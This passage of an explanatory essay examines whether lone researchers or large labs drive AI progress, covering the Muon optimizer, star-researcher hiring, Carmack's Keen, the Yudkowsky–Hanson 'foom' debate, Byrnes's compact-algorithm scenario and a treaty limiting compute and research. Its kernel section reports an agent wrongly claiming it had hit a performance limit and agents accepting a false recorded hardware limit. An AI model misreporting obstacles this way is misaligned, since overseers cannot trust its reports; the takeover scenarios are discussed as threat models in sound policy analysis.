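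The largest comparison supports Moonshot's choice. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested models with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters and found that Muon matched or beat AdamW at the usual batch size (the number of tokens processed before each update). Unlike AdamW, Muon continued to improve with larger batches. Larger batches let companies with big clusters use more GPUs on each update and finish the run sooner, a benefit that token or FLOP counts don't measure.

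A lower pre-training error may also not lead to a better finished model. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that, in models with 60 million parameters, Muon always had the lower error before fine-tuning. But after training on enough text, the AdamW models learned new tasks with less forgetting. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) reports better results for Muon in models twenty times as large, given plenty of pre-training text. After fine-tuning, models that used Muon throughout solved 33.8 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 27.8 per cent for those that used AdamW throughout.

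Muon is therefore probably a real but modest improvement for large models, saving between a tenth and a half of the pre-training compute. At frontier scale, even a tenth would cover the salaries of many engineers.

### Dividing the credit

Jordan deserves credit for Muon, but the field might have arrived at it soon anyway. Others had equalised singular values twice before, and Bernstein was already working on the theory. The missing parts were a fast calculation and convincing evidence that the method beat a tuned AdamW. Jordan supplied both in public, which gave large companies a good reason to spend time on Muon.

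People outside Moonshot could also have solved the next problems. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that others added weight decay to Muon and noticed the trouble with update sizes at about the same time. But far fewer people had the hardware to test whether the fixes worked. By the usual formula, pre-training Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than a million times as much as the speedrun entry that introduced Muon.

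It makes little sense to split the credit between Jordan and Moonshot by percentage, because Moonshot would have had nothing to scale up without Jordan's method, and the method would have lost much of its advantage on large models without the corrections. One person was enough to invent the method because a contest had made testing cheap and Moonshot could read the code.

Muon's success doesn't show that individuals' ideas usually get this far. Michael Crawshaw, a researcher joining the Flatiron Institute, told the Simons Foundation that a decade of attempts to replace Adam, the optimizer AdamW is based on, had left a "giant graveyard of algorithms that nobody uses". *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes how three Yale students tried a couple of dozen ideas on the speedrun in the spring of 2026. Most made the results worse, and the one that set a record saved 0.6 seconds. Four of the failures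 were optimizers that need more than 1,500 steps to warm up, which is longer than the whole run, so some of them might still help a large model.

To find out how often large laboratories adopt such ideas, someone would have to list the optimizers researchers proposed in a given year and count those that a large laboratory later used. Muon would be on that list, but people know its history because it succeeded.

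## Does hiring famous researchers buy progress?

Moonshot could use Muon for free because Keller Jordan had published the code. A company that wants methods its rivals keep secret usually has to hire people who know them. In 2025 and 2026, the largest companies competed for *star researchers*, whose past results lead employers or investors to pay far more for them than for typical colleagues. Meta hired many, Google lost several, and investors put billions of dollars into companies that other star researchers had founded. The later results at these companies are a rough test of whether progress follows famous people.

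### Why a company might pay so much

The main argument for very high pay is based on the cost of compute. If a company spends $50 billion on compute and a researcher finds a way to get the same results with 1 per cent less, the company saves $500 million. *Zuckerberg’in peşinden koştuğu yapay zekâ yıldızı Meta’dan ayrılıyor*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Dünya, argues more generally that one researcher's method can affect how efficiently a company uses billions of dollars' worth of infrastructure.

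By this reasoning, a small improvement would cover the cost of even the largest reported offer. According to press reports that Dünya repeats, Meta offered the engineer Andrew Tulloch more than $1 billion over six years. That is about $167 million a year, or about 0.3 per cent of $50 billion. Meta said at the time that the published figures were wrong, and Tulloch's actual pay is not public.

The weakness in the argument is that $500 million is the value of the improvement, and the company might have got the improvement without the new researcher. A better estimate of what the hire is worth is

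value = S × g × (p₁ − p₀)

Suppose a company spends $50 billion on compute and an improvement would save 1 per cent of that, or $500 million. If hiring a famous researcher raises the company's chance of getting the improvement from 40 to 50 per cent, the hire is worth $50 million, a tenth of the full saving.

In AI, p₀ is often high. The transformer, FlashAttention and Muon were all published, so every company could use them without hiring anyone. An employer gains most from a star's method if it can keep the method secret or use it before its rivals do. But g can be much larger than 1 per cent, and a saving can last for years, so a hire could still be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

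The formula also shows why rich companies can outbid small ones. The same researcher, with the same chances of success, is worth only $1 million to a laboratory that spends $1 billion on compute.

### Meta starts again

Meta released Llama 4, its last major models before the hiring began, in April 2025, and they were a disappointment. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that Meta gave LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, a version of its Maverick model tuned to please voters. The standard version ranked 32nd. Maverick did better on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, scoring 50 to DeepSeek V3's 53. But other companies already had reasoning models, and Maverick was not one.

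That June, Zuckerberg put all of Meta's AI work into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025) reported that the lab's head, Alexandr Wang, came to Meta as part of a $14.3 billion deal with his company, Scale AI, which labels training data. An internal memo listed 11 researchers who had joined from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some offers to OpenAI staff were rumoured to be worth $100 million.

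The new organisation released its first model, Muse Spark, about nine months later. According to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026), it scored 52 on the index as it stood that April, compared with 18 for Maverick, and only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher. Some of this improvement probably came from the move to reasoning models. DeepSeek had published a recipe for training them before Meta hired any of these people.

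Meta then released new models quickly. The table compares each model's score with the highest score on the index at the time. Artificial Analysis changed its tests during the year, so scores in different rows are not comparable, and the gaps between Meta's score and the top score are only roughly comparable.

| Date in 2026 | Meta's model | Score | Highest score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | 60 | 9 |
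| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | 61 | 7 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | 66 | 4 |
| October, at launch | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 58 | 2 |
| After Gemini 4 Carbon's release | Muse Wonder Full | 50 | 59 | 9 |

The first three rows come from Artificial Analysis' reports *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) and *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). The October launch score comes from Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*, which put the model second to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The last row comes from Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), which put the same model nine points behind Google's. The two articles also give different scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so their scores probably come from different versions or settings of the tests, and Meta may have lost less ground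 than the table suggests.

In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Meta released Muse Ember that week, a cheap model for repetitive tasks. So by late 2026 Meta had come close to the frontier without taking the lead. Its models were also good value. In September Muse Spark 1.3 cost $0.55 per task on the index, while two rivals with the same score cost about $0.95. Price is only a partial measure of efficiency, though, because Meta sets its own prices and can afford to sell cheaply.

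Meta's recovery fits the view that talent matters, but Meta also invested heavily in infrastructure and reorganised the company. Its planned capital spending rose from about $70 billion in 2025 to between $115 billion and $135 billion in 2026, according to daily.dev, a news site for programmers. It trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a new gigawatt-scale data centre. The Straits Times' *Meta head of product for ‘AI for work’ transformation leaving company* reports that Meta laid off 10 per cent of staff and moved nearly as many to new units as part of a company-wide reorganisation around AI.

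In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57, six points more than Meta's newest model, although Moonshot had far less money. A lab can therefore reach this level without enormous pay packages. Meta may still have needed its new researchers to recover as fast as it did, since it had to rebuild a team that had just produced a weak model.

### Who left Meta

Some of the new hires did not stay long. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in September 2025 that Ethan Knight had returned to OpenAI after less than a month in Meta's core lab, and that two other AI researchers had left Meta without joining that lab. Building a group of stars can also mean losing people who want to work on something else. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, left after 12 years to start a company. He reportedly could not work enough on *world models*, which learn to simulate physical surroundings, because Meta was concentrating on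 language models.

Andrew Tulloch returned to Meta in October 2025, having worked there for about 11 years before leaving for OpenAI in 2023. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in September 2026 that he was leaving again and had waited until Meta launched its new Muse assistant and models. The article relied on one unnamed person and gave no reason for his departure. Meta may still have gained something valuable in those 11 months, because a company keeps the code and methods an employee leaves behind, although the employee also takes that knowledge to the next job.

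Putting many stars together may bring less benefit than their individual records suggest. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a 2011 study of Wall Street research teams, which found that results got slightly worse once a team had too many high performers. However, analysts who write about shares do very different work from people who train a model together.

### Google after its stars left

Google had the opposite experience. It paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer and a team of researchers, but Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced the same week that he was moving to Anthropic. On 5 August, Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, four of Google's best-known engineers and researchers, left to start a company called Discovery Loop. According to Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership, DeepMind CEO Hassabis new chief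 scientist*, Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer had led Gemini's development together until recently.

The same day, Demis Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's technology chief, took over. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) links the restructuring to delays as well as departures. Google had planned to release the main version of its latest Gemini model in June and still hadn't done so.

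Many people thought Google was in trouble. Alphabet's shares fell 4 per cent, according to The Standard's *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* (2026). The Straits Times' *Google AI veterans depart in seismic leadership shift* (2026) warned that recruitment might become harder because only a few engineers worldwide have extensive experience building very large AI models. It also reported criticism that Google had been slow to turn its research into useful products, especially for programming.

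Twelve weeks later, on 28 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second on its test of programming agents and first on its index, where it scored 59, one point more than Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Carbon in November, but Google had gone from having a delayed flagship model to ranking first without six of its most famous people.

Google may still have needed them. When the four left in August, Hassabis told staff that Gemini 4 was already making great progress, so Carbon probably used a lot of work that they had led or approved. Google also had thousands of other people to finish the job. A large organisation can evidently lose several leaders of a project that is well under way and still finish it. A model that Google starts from scratch after August will be a better test of what it lost.

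Shazeer's two years at Google are also hard to judge. While he was one of the three leaders, Google released Gemini 3, which many in the industry thought had closed the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic. If Google spent $50 billion a year on compute, an efficiency gain of 2.7 per cent over two years would have covered the $2.7 billion. A person who helped design the transformer could plausibly have produced a gain of that size, but nobody outside Google can say whether Shazeer did. We can learn even less from the companies that hired Shazeer and Jumper, because OpenAI and Anthropic already had models ahead of Meta's in April, before either man arrived.

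### Companies built on a founder's reputation

Investors have backed famous researchers even more boldly than employers have. Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and within a year it had raised $1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, which rose to $32 billion by April 2025. Verdict, a business news site, pointed out in early 2026 that the company had not released a product. Because the company keeps its research secret, the lack of a product doesn't show whether it is doing well or badly. After the company turned down Meta's offer to buy it, Meta hired one of its founders, Daniel Gross.

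There is more public evidence about Thinking Machines Lab. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded it in February 2025 and brought about 20 people from OpenAI. It raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion before it had a product. By January 2026 its only product was Tinker, a service for adapting existing language models to new tasks. By then it had also lost three co-founders. Tulloch went to Meta, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz went to OpenAI.

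The company later released its own models. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis found that Inkling Small scored within a point of the company's larger Inkling model with less than a third of the parameters. In November its Inkling 2 Mini scored 20 on the index. The leading model scored 65, but Inkling 2 Mini is a small model that anyone can download, and no model that uses as few parameters per token scored higher. Inkling 2 Mini is a *looped transformer*, which passes each token through some of the same layers several times. The founders' experience seems to have produced competent and efficient models, but the company's $12 billion valuation implied much more.

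Discovery Loop is too new to have a record. It raised $1.2 billion in its first funding round and has a founding team of 43 people, according to CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*. That is about $28 million per person, though some of the money will presumably pay for compute. The company is trying to automate research, starting with its own. Dean wrote that each member of the team was at least ten times as productive as people at other organisations he knew. Infobae notes that the company gave no data to support this, disclosed no valuation and announced no products. Alphabet is an investor, so Google may still profit from the work of people who left.

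LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, works on world models. Ineffable Intelligence, which David Silver founded after leading DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, is pursuing reinforcement learning. An index of language models would therefore be a poor way to judge either company. If either succeeds, that will be strong evidence for the visionary view, because its founder will have been right about a direction most large laboratories had neglected.

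These companies show that a famous name can attract a lot of money quickly. This helps research because the money buys chips and lets unusual projects go ahead, but it also makes the effect of talent harder to see. If Safe Superintelligence makes a breakthrough with billions of dollars' worth of compute, a less famous person with equally good ideas might never have had the chance to try.

### What else high pay can buy

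A researcher's pay partly reflects how many companies want to hire them. Suppose one company thinks a researcher is worth $300 million and another thinks $200 million. The first can win with an offer just above $200 million, so the researcher's pay depends on what the losing bidder was willing to offer. If both companies have guessed too high, the winner will pay too much. Bidding also tends to favour whichever company has overestimated the researcher the most.

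Investors can add to this by funding companies that compete for the same people. In *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar*, Renbarger and Weber (2026) observe that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, for example, led Thinking Machines' $2 billion round and is also a major backer of OpenAI. By January 2026, they reported, even some companies that build products on other firms' models were making eight-figure offers, and the programming company Cursor was said to have given an intern a $20 million package.

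A company may also pay to weaken a competitor. When Meta recruited from OpenAI, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said it felt as though someone had broken into their home. OpenAI had to adjust its pay to keep its remaining staff. If losing a researcher costs a rival $200 million, and the companies compete for the same customers, hiring that person could be worthwhile even if they achieve little in the new job and the field as a whole gains nothing.

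New employees also know how their old laboratory worked. Renbarger and Weber describe valuable intellectual property that exists mainly in the minds of top researchers, which can cause legal disputes when they move. Even without revealing a secret method, a researcher can avoid approaches they have seen fail. Rivals gained just from knowing that o1 worked, and a former OpenAI employee would know much more. This knowledge could explain why hiring helped Meta catch up. It would help much less with taking the lead, which requires solving problems that no laboratory has solved yet.

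Renbarger and Weber say it's hard to know whether these packages reflect what a few people are really worth or a bubble in valuations. They think the return of researchers from Thinking Machines to OpenAI could be a sign of a bubble, because the researchers chose a more established company over a share in a young one. Valuations measure what investors expect, and investors in a young laboratory can make money without scientific success if a larger company buys the team.

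Past success is also an imperfect guide. A breakthrough usually depends on skill, luck, colleagues and good timing, and an employer can only hire the skill. Suppose half of the variation in researchers' results comes from lasting differences in skill and the rest is luck. If a researcher's last result was four standard deviations above average, we would then expect the next to be about two above. That is still excellent, but an employer that pays for a repeat of the last result will usually be disappointed.

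### Why talent is so hard to isolate

At Meta, new researchers, new managers and much more compute arrived at nearly the same time. Google lost its star researchers, changed its management and finished a model it had already started. The founders of the new companies brought in money as well as ideas. To isolate the effect of talent, we would need to know how well Meta would have done with the same data centres and its old staff, or how Google would have ranked if the six had stayed.

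Researchers may also leave because a project is late or because managers have cut their compute, as happened to one of Shazeer's teams. The project might then do badly even if their departure had no effect. Azoulay and Waldinger avoided much of this problem by studying deaths and political dismissals, which are very different from resignations at AI companies.

Failed recruitment attempts would give somewhat better evidence. Meta could compare projects whose preferred candidate accepted an offer with similar projects whose candidate declined, and measure how much compute each project later saved. The comparison would be imperfect because researchers are more likely to accept when they expect a project to succeed. But it would compare teams within one company, with similar chips and the same managers, which none of the public cases do.

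## Could one person or a small group build general AI?

John Carmack started his AI company, Keen Technologies, with two employees and $20 million, far less than investors gave Thinking Machines Lab or Discovery Loop. Keen's goal is *general AI*, a system that can learn any intellectual task a person can do. Carmack was the lead programmer of the video games Doom and Quake, and later chief technology officer of the virtual-reality headset maker Oculus.

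In a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, John Carmack explained why he thought one person or a small group could build general AI. He expected the code to run to tens of thousands of lines, not millions, so one person could conceivably write it, unlike the code for a web browser or an operating system. He bet that fewer than six important insights were missing and that each would fit on the back of an envelope. He also thought that early versions of these insights probably existed in old papers, because researchers at Google, OpenAI and Meta tend to follow one another and neglect older work.

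But Carmack expected that anyone building general AI would need a large computer. He guessed that running a human-level system would take thousands of GPUs and cost about $1,000 an hour at first. He rejected the idea that such a system could suddenly take over the world, because data centres take years to build. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for V3, Keen's $20 million would rent 1,000 GPUs for about 14 months, with nothing left for salaries.

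### Does short code mean little work?

Carmack was probably right that the central code can be short. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a program that trains a copy of the smallest GPT-2 model, has about 600 lines. A frontier lab needs far more code to prepare data and coordinate thousands of chips, but the basic method is much the same.

However, a program's length is a poor guide to how hard it was to find. Muon's update rule takes only a few lines, but several groups had worked on similar rules before Keller Jordan made one practical. The difficulty depends a lot on whether each missing idea helps by itself. Suppose six ideas are missing and there are 20 plausible versions of each. If each idea improves the results by itself, a programmer needs at most 6 × 20 = 120 experiments to find them all. If nothing works until all six are right, there are 20⁶, or 64 million, combinations to try.

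If building general AI took only 120 experiments, one person could run them, but so could everyone else, and large laboratories would notice the early improvements and overtake. With 64 million combinations to search, trial and error would be hopeless for anyone, so a person with unusually good judgement might be decisive. A lone programmer therefore has the best chance of getting there before large laboratories when success is least likely for everyone.

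### What Keen has shown

In May 2025, *John Carmack is working on game-playing robots* reported that Keen still had only six people. That month Carmack described its research at a conference in Edmonton. According to Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), he argued that AI researchers had become too comfortable with "turn-based" simulations, in which the world waits for the program to decide. Keen had built a robot that played a real Atari console using a camera and a mechanical joystick.

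*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that other laboratories can copy. A camera watches a screen that shows the game and the reward, a desktop computer chooses one of 18 actions, and motors move the joystick. The camera and computer are ordinary consumer products, and according to the paper, a home 3D printer can make the joystick robot's parts in about 12 hours. The paper has five authors, including Carmack and Richard Sutton.

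DeepMind had already trained programs to play Atari games in simulation, starting in 2013, and by 2020 its programs had reached human level on nearly all the games. Keen's robot adds difficulties that simulations leave out, such as delays and imperfect machinery. It is a useful way to test learning methods and a good example of what six people can do, but it isn't evidence that Keen has found any of the missing insights.

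The robot also seems to conflict with what Carmack said in 2022. He called working with physical objects in real time "an enormous handicap" and said he would almost write off anyone who made robots central to building general AI. But he already wanted his systems to work at the speed of real life, and the robot is mainly a test of that.

In July 2026 Sutton left Keen to start his own laboratory. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton wants to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. In Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack’s New Holy Grail*, Carmack gave Keen's effort a 60 per cent chance of initial success by 2030. His largest contribution to AI so far may be accidental. In his *UpperBound 25 talk notes*, he takes some pride in Quake having driven the development of GPUs.

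### The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

Carmack thought one person might write the code for general AI but would still need the rest of the world's data centres. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a stronger claim in 2008, in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. He thought a small project with a few deep insights could build an AI that improved itself and overtook everyone else. People call this scenario "foom". *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a later critique, describes it as an AI going from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilisation within days or hours.

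Yudkowsky's main evidence came from evolution. Human brains are only about three times as large as those of chimpanzees and have a similar structure, yet only people build cities and rockets. He concluded that a modest change to the design of a mind can have enormous effects.

He also used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, to show how suddenly a process can take off. If each neutron leads to k new ones, the number after n generations is

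neutrons = starting number × kⁿ

A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to an average of 0.9994 neutrons in the next generation. Fermi's team raised that figure to 1.0006, at which the number of neutrons doubled about every 1,155 generations, or roughly two minutes in their reactor. Yudkowsky thought AI might cross a similar threshold once each improvement it made to itself led to more than one further improvement. The analogy shows that a small change can have a sudden effect, but it doesn't show that AI research has such a threshold or that a small team would reach it first.

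Hanson's evidence came from economic history. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, every 1,000 years once they farmed, and about every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. No small group kept the benefits of either change to itself, because others copied or bought the new methods. Hanson thought AI could bring another acceleration just as large, and he expected it to come from many tools and much accumulated knowledge, shared across a whole economy.

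In the 1960s, Douglas Engelbart's laboratory in California built the first computer mouse and an early system of linked documents, and used its own tools to design better ones. Hanson asked why this group had not pulled ahead of the rest of the world if self-improvement is so powerful. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools helped people write and search, but the same human brains still did the thinking. A faster attention kernel is limited in the same way, because the rest of the program runs as slowly as before. An AI that redesigned itself would also speed up the thinking.

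Hanson later argued that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and that single discoveries are rarely big enough to give one team a decisive lead. Citations follow much the same pattern across academic fields, with a few very influential papers and many minor ones, so he saw no reason to expect unusually large breakthroughs in AI.

Yudkowsky responded in 2017 by citing AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, starting with random moves and no human games. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the more complex version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that a simple, general design could quickly make centuries of human knowledge unnecessary. Hanson replied that Go is a single narrow task, so the program was a better tool and not a step towards one system that does everything. The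 result also needed an organisation, since 17 people wrote the paper and they had Google's chips.

### What language models have settled

Neither man predicted language models, but their success bears on much of what the two disagreed about.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Language models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reaches the frontier? | Possibly one small project | Many organisations | Several large companies, close together |
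| Where does ability come from? | A few deep insights | Many tools and a lot of knowledge | One general method, but enormous amounts of text |
| Do rivals share progress? | Very little | A lot | A lot, through papers, public models and staff who move |
| Can one team suddenly overtake the world? | Yes | Very unlikely | Nobody has, but the test may be still to come |

Hanson was closer to right about who would build the best systems. OpenAI kept secret how it built o1, but two companies matched the model within about four months. The transformer fits his view less well, since it seems to account for most of the measured gain in efficiency. But Google published it, and its advantage grew over years as companies bought more compute, so even this major idea did not produce a sudden lead.

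Yudkowsky was closer than Hanson to predicting the form of the technology. Hanson had praised Cyc, a project whose staff typed in millions of facts and rules about everyday life, and had thought that detailed computer copies of human brains might well arrive before general AI. Language models instead acquire their knowledge through one general procedure, and the same model can write programs and translate poetry. But they needed far more text and compute than a small project could afford.

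None of this tests what would happen if someone found a method that needs neither.

### Byrnes's case for a new kind of algorithm

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, predicts in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that language models will never reach superintelligence and that someone will find a different algorithm that gets there with very little compute. His evidence is the human brain. Its cortex, the outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The brain's design fits in a fairly small genome, and people with this one design invented farming, science and computers. He concludes that a compact, general method of learning must exist, even though neuroscientists don't yet understand it.

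Byrnes guesses that training such an AI would take less than a thousandth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4, which puts it below about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Ten H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could supply that much compute in two months. He also guesses that getting from the first clearly impressive version to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research, or at most the work of 15 people over two years.

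Byrnes expects only the last stage of the work to be short. Researchers have already spent decades on the problem, and he expects the method to take perhaps another 5 to 25 years to arrive. Language models become useful early because they imitate human writing, but a brain-like AI would have to work everything out from scratch, as AlphaGo Zero did. Byrnes argues that by the time it could do anything language models can't, it would be almost finished. A small group might therefore complete it before anyone else paid attention, although the group would have built on research published by thousands of other people.

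The most detailed reply came from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in the comments beneath the essay. He argued that the first working version of a new algorithm would probably be inefficient and need a very large computing cluster. He expected someone with far more chips to have automated large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. He also pointed out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet reaching today's models took many years of work.

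Greenblatt also questioned the comparison with Go. He estimated that going from a skilled human player to a strongly superhuman one took 30 to 300 times as much compute. That is quick by historical standards, but it favors whoever has 300 times as many chips.

Another commenter argued that evolution works in small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared. That would make the search more like the one with 120 experiments, where progress is visible. Byrnes replied that language models can already do anything early versions of the algorithm could do. This is his best point, because an unfinished alternative becomes easier to overlook as language models improve.

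In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander doubts that a new approach would stay small for long. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, mostly because companies had to scale up, which they have now done. A frontier laboratory could quickly give a promising method enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain. But Alexander also thinks these laboratories won't risk pursuing new approaches while language models keep improving, which would leave a small group with few competitors. How long the group kept its lead would depend on how soon outsiders noticed. Carmack thought the big laboratories could reproduce each other's announced results in a month or two.

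Byrnes also argues that a simple idea can stay hidden for a long time even when finding it would bring fame and money. His example is the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that mathematicians have failed to solve for well over a century. If AI can help find such ideas, the companies with the strongest AI may well discover the new algorithm he expects, but Byrnes doubts this because he thinks language models will remain useful research tools and not become independent researchers.

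The brain is good evidence that an efficient algorithm for general intelligence is possible, but much weaker evidence that a small group would finish one first. That would also require early versions to be cheap to run and easy for others to overlook. The history of language models suggests that early versions would be expensive, though a different kind of algorithm might not be.

### Rules for chips and rules for ideas

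Governments can regulate frontier AI through its compute because training takes thousands of expensive chips, which are hard to hide. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Regulating compute makes sense if progress needs large organisations. But if Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of people and groups around the world could train a superintelligence once the method was known, and governments would gain little from watching every big data centre.

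MIRI has tried to cover both possibilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have ruled out Kimi K2, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

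At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴. The limits would therefore work well against a secret language model like today's, but would do little about Byrnes's scenario. A run of 2 × 10²² FLOP would legally need approval, but inspectors might never find out about it, because ten H100s are few enough to keep anywhere.

This is one reason the draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take 10²² after a little over four years of research. A single discovery could also bring years of progress at once, and they admit that a successful method outside deep learning would probably need so little compute that the treaty would fail. The treaty would forbid research that advances towards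 superintelligence, and inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Governments would enforce the research ban through intelligence work, interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

The threefold figure may exaggerate the danger from small computers. The experiments on transformers suggest that the largest gains grow with scale, so they would be smaller on small computers.

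The forbidden research would also be hard to define. The run that introduced Muon cost about $7 and used thousands of times less compute than the threshold for monitoring, but a trillion-parameter model later depended on the method. A ban strict enough to stop such work would have to cover students who rent GPUs. It would also stop improvements that make harmless AI cheaper. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea and want the ban to be as narrow as possible, with exceptions for specialised uses such as self-driving cars.

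Byrnes would like general AI to arrive later, but he thinks such a ban is too unlikely to be worth discussing. In his view, the dangerous work is researchers testing small models and posting the results online. He mentions an earlier American attempt to restrict the export of an algorithm, which courts found unconstitutional and which failed to stop the algorithm from spreading. He also worries that campaigns against language models help researchers who want to replace them with something more powerful, because those researchers can present their work as the safe alternative.

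Tracking researchers also raises civil liberties concerns. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. Their argument is only as strong as the case that superintelligence is near and that the treaty would stop it.

The plan also has a practical gap, because a list of people with the right skills would miss newcomers. The lone inventor in these scenarios could easily be one. Carmack knew little about modern AI when OpenAI tried to recruit him. He asked Ilya Sutskever for a reading list, received a binder of papers and taught himself from it.

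Limits on chips would still slow down a new method if its first version is inefficient, as Greenblatt expects. Limits on research matter most if Byrnes is right, but they would also be hardest to enforce then, because a few people with ordinary equipment could do the work in private.

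## What changes when AI systems do the engineering and the research?

A lone inventor could do far more if AI agents wrote the code and ran the experiments. By late 2026, agents were doing a large share of both at the leading laboratories. They do best when a computer can check the result, as with kernels, where a test program can compare the output with correct results and time the run.

### Kernels written by AI

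*Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes KernelSeek, a method for guiding a coding agent with short questions. The researchers used it to write two attention kernels, one for Nvidia's H200 (a close relative of the H100) and one for the B200. The agent started from slow kernels and could not use Nvidia's libraries of ready-made parts. A test program checked and timed each new version, and made the agent continue if it tried to stop before meeting the goal.

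The finished kernels gave correct answers in every test they could run. On average, they were 1.16 times as fast as FlashAttention-3 on the H200 and 1.46 times as fast as FlashAttention-4 on the B200. Compared with the fastest kernel available for each test, including Nvidia's own, they were only 1.10 times as fast on the H200 and 1.07 times as fast on the B200. On the B200, the agent's kernel matched or beat the best alternative in only 63 of 124 tests, and Nvidia's library was faster at reading prompts and at answering many users at once. The kernels also can't replace FlashAttention in training, because they don't calculate corrections to the parameters.

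People sent the agent 162 messages and wrote none of the code. Between messages, it took about 11,500 actions, such as editing a file or running a test. The most useful messages were questions that prompted the agent to recheck its conclusions. At one point it reported that it had reached a performance limit. After a question led it to look outside the kernel, it found that another part of the program was wasting a few microseconds on every call. Fixing this raised the average speed from 1.02 to 1.13 times that of FlashAttention-3.

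Oliaro's group had first built an agent that worked without people and had much more information, including extracts from technical documents and notes from earlier attempts. On the same 26 tests, it reached only half of FlashAttention-3's speed in 133 attempts, and almost all its progress came in the first 35. The notes seem to have made things worse. One note recorded a hardware limit as definitive, and the agent accepted it in later sessions, although FlashAttention-3 did not run into that limit.

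The comparison is not entirely fair, because each agent had only one run and the guided one had already spent two days on a similar task. The person asking the questions also knew enough about systems engineering to choose the right measurement. Oliaro and colleagues have turned the recurring questions into a list that an agent can ask itself, but have not tested whether the list can replace the person. Close guidance may not always be necessary, since AVO, a more independent agent they mention, beat FlashAttention-4 by up to 10.5 per cent after exploring more than 500 directions in seven days.

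### A hiring test that stopped working

Tristan Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes how Anthropic's models caught up with applicants for systems engineering jobs. Since early 2024, more than 1,000 candidates have taken a test in which they sped up a program on a simulated chip. Dozens of them now work at Anthropic. Several of the best came straight from university, so the company could find excellent systems engineers without relying on past achievements.

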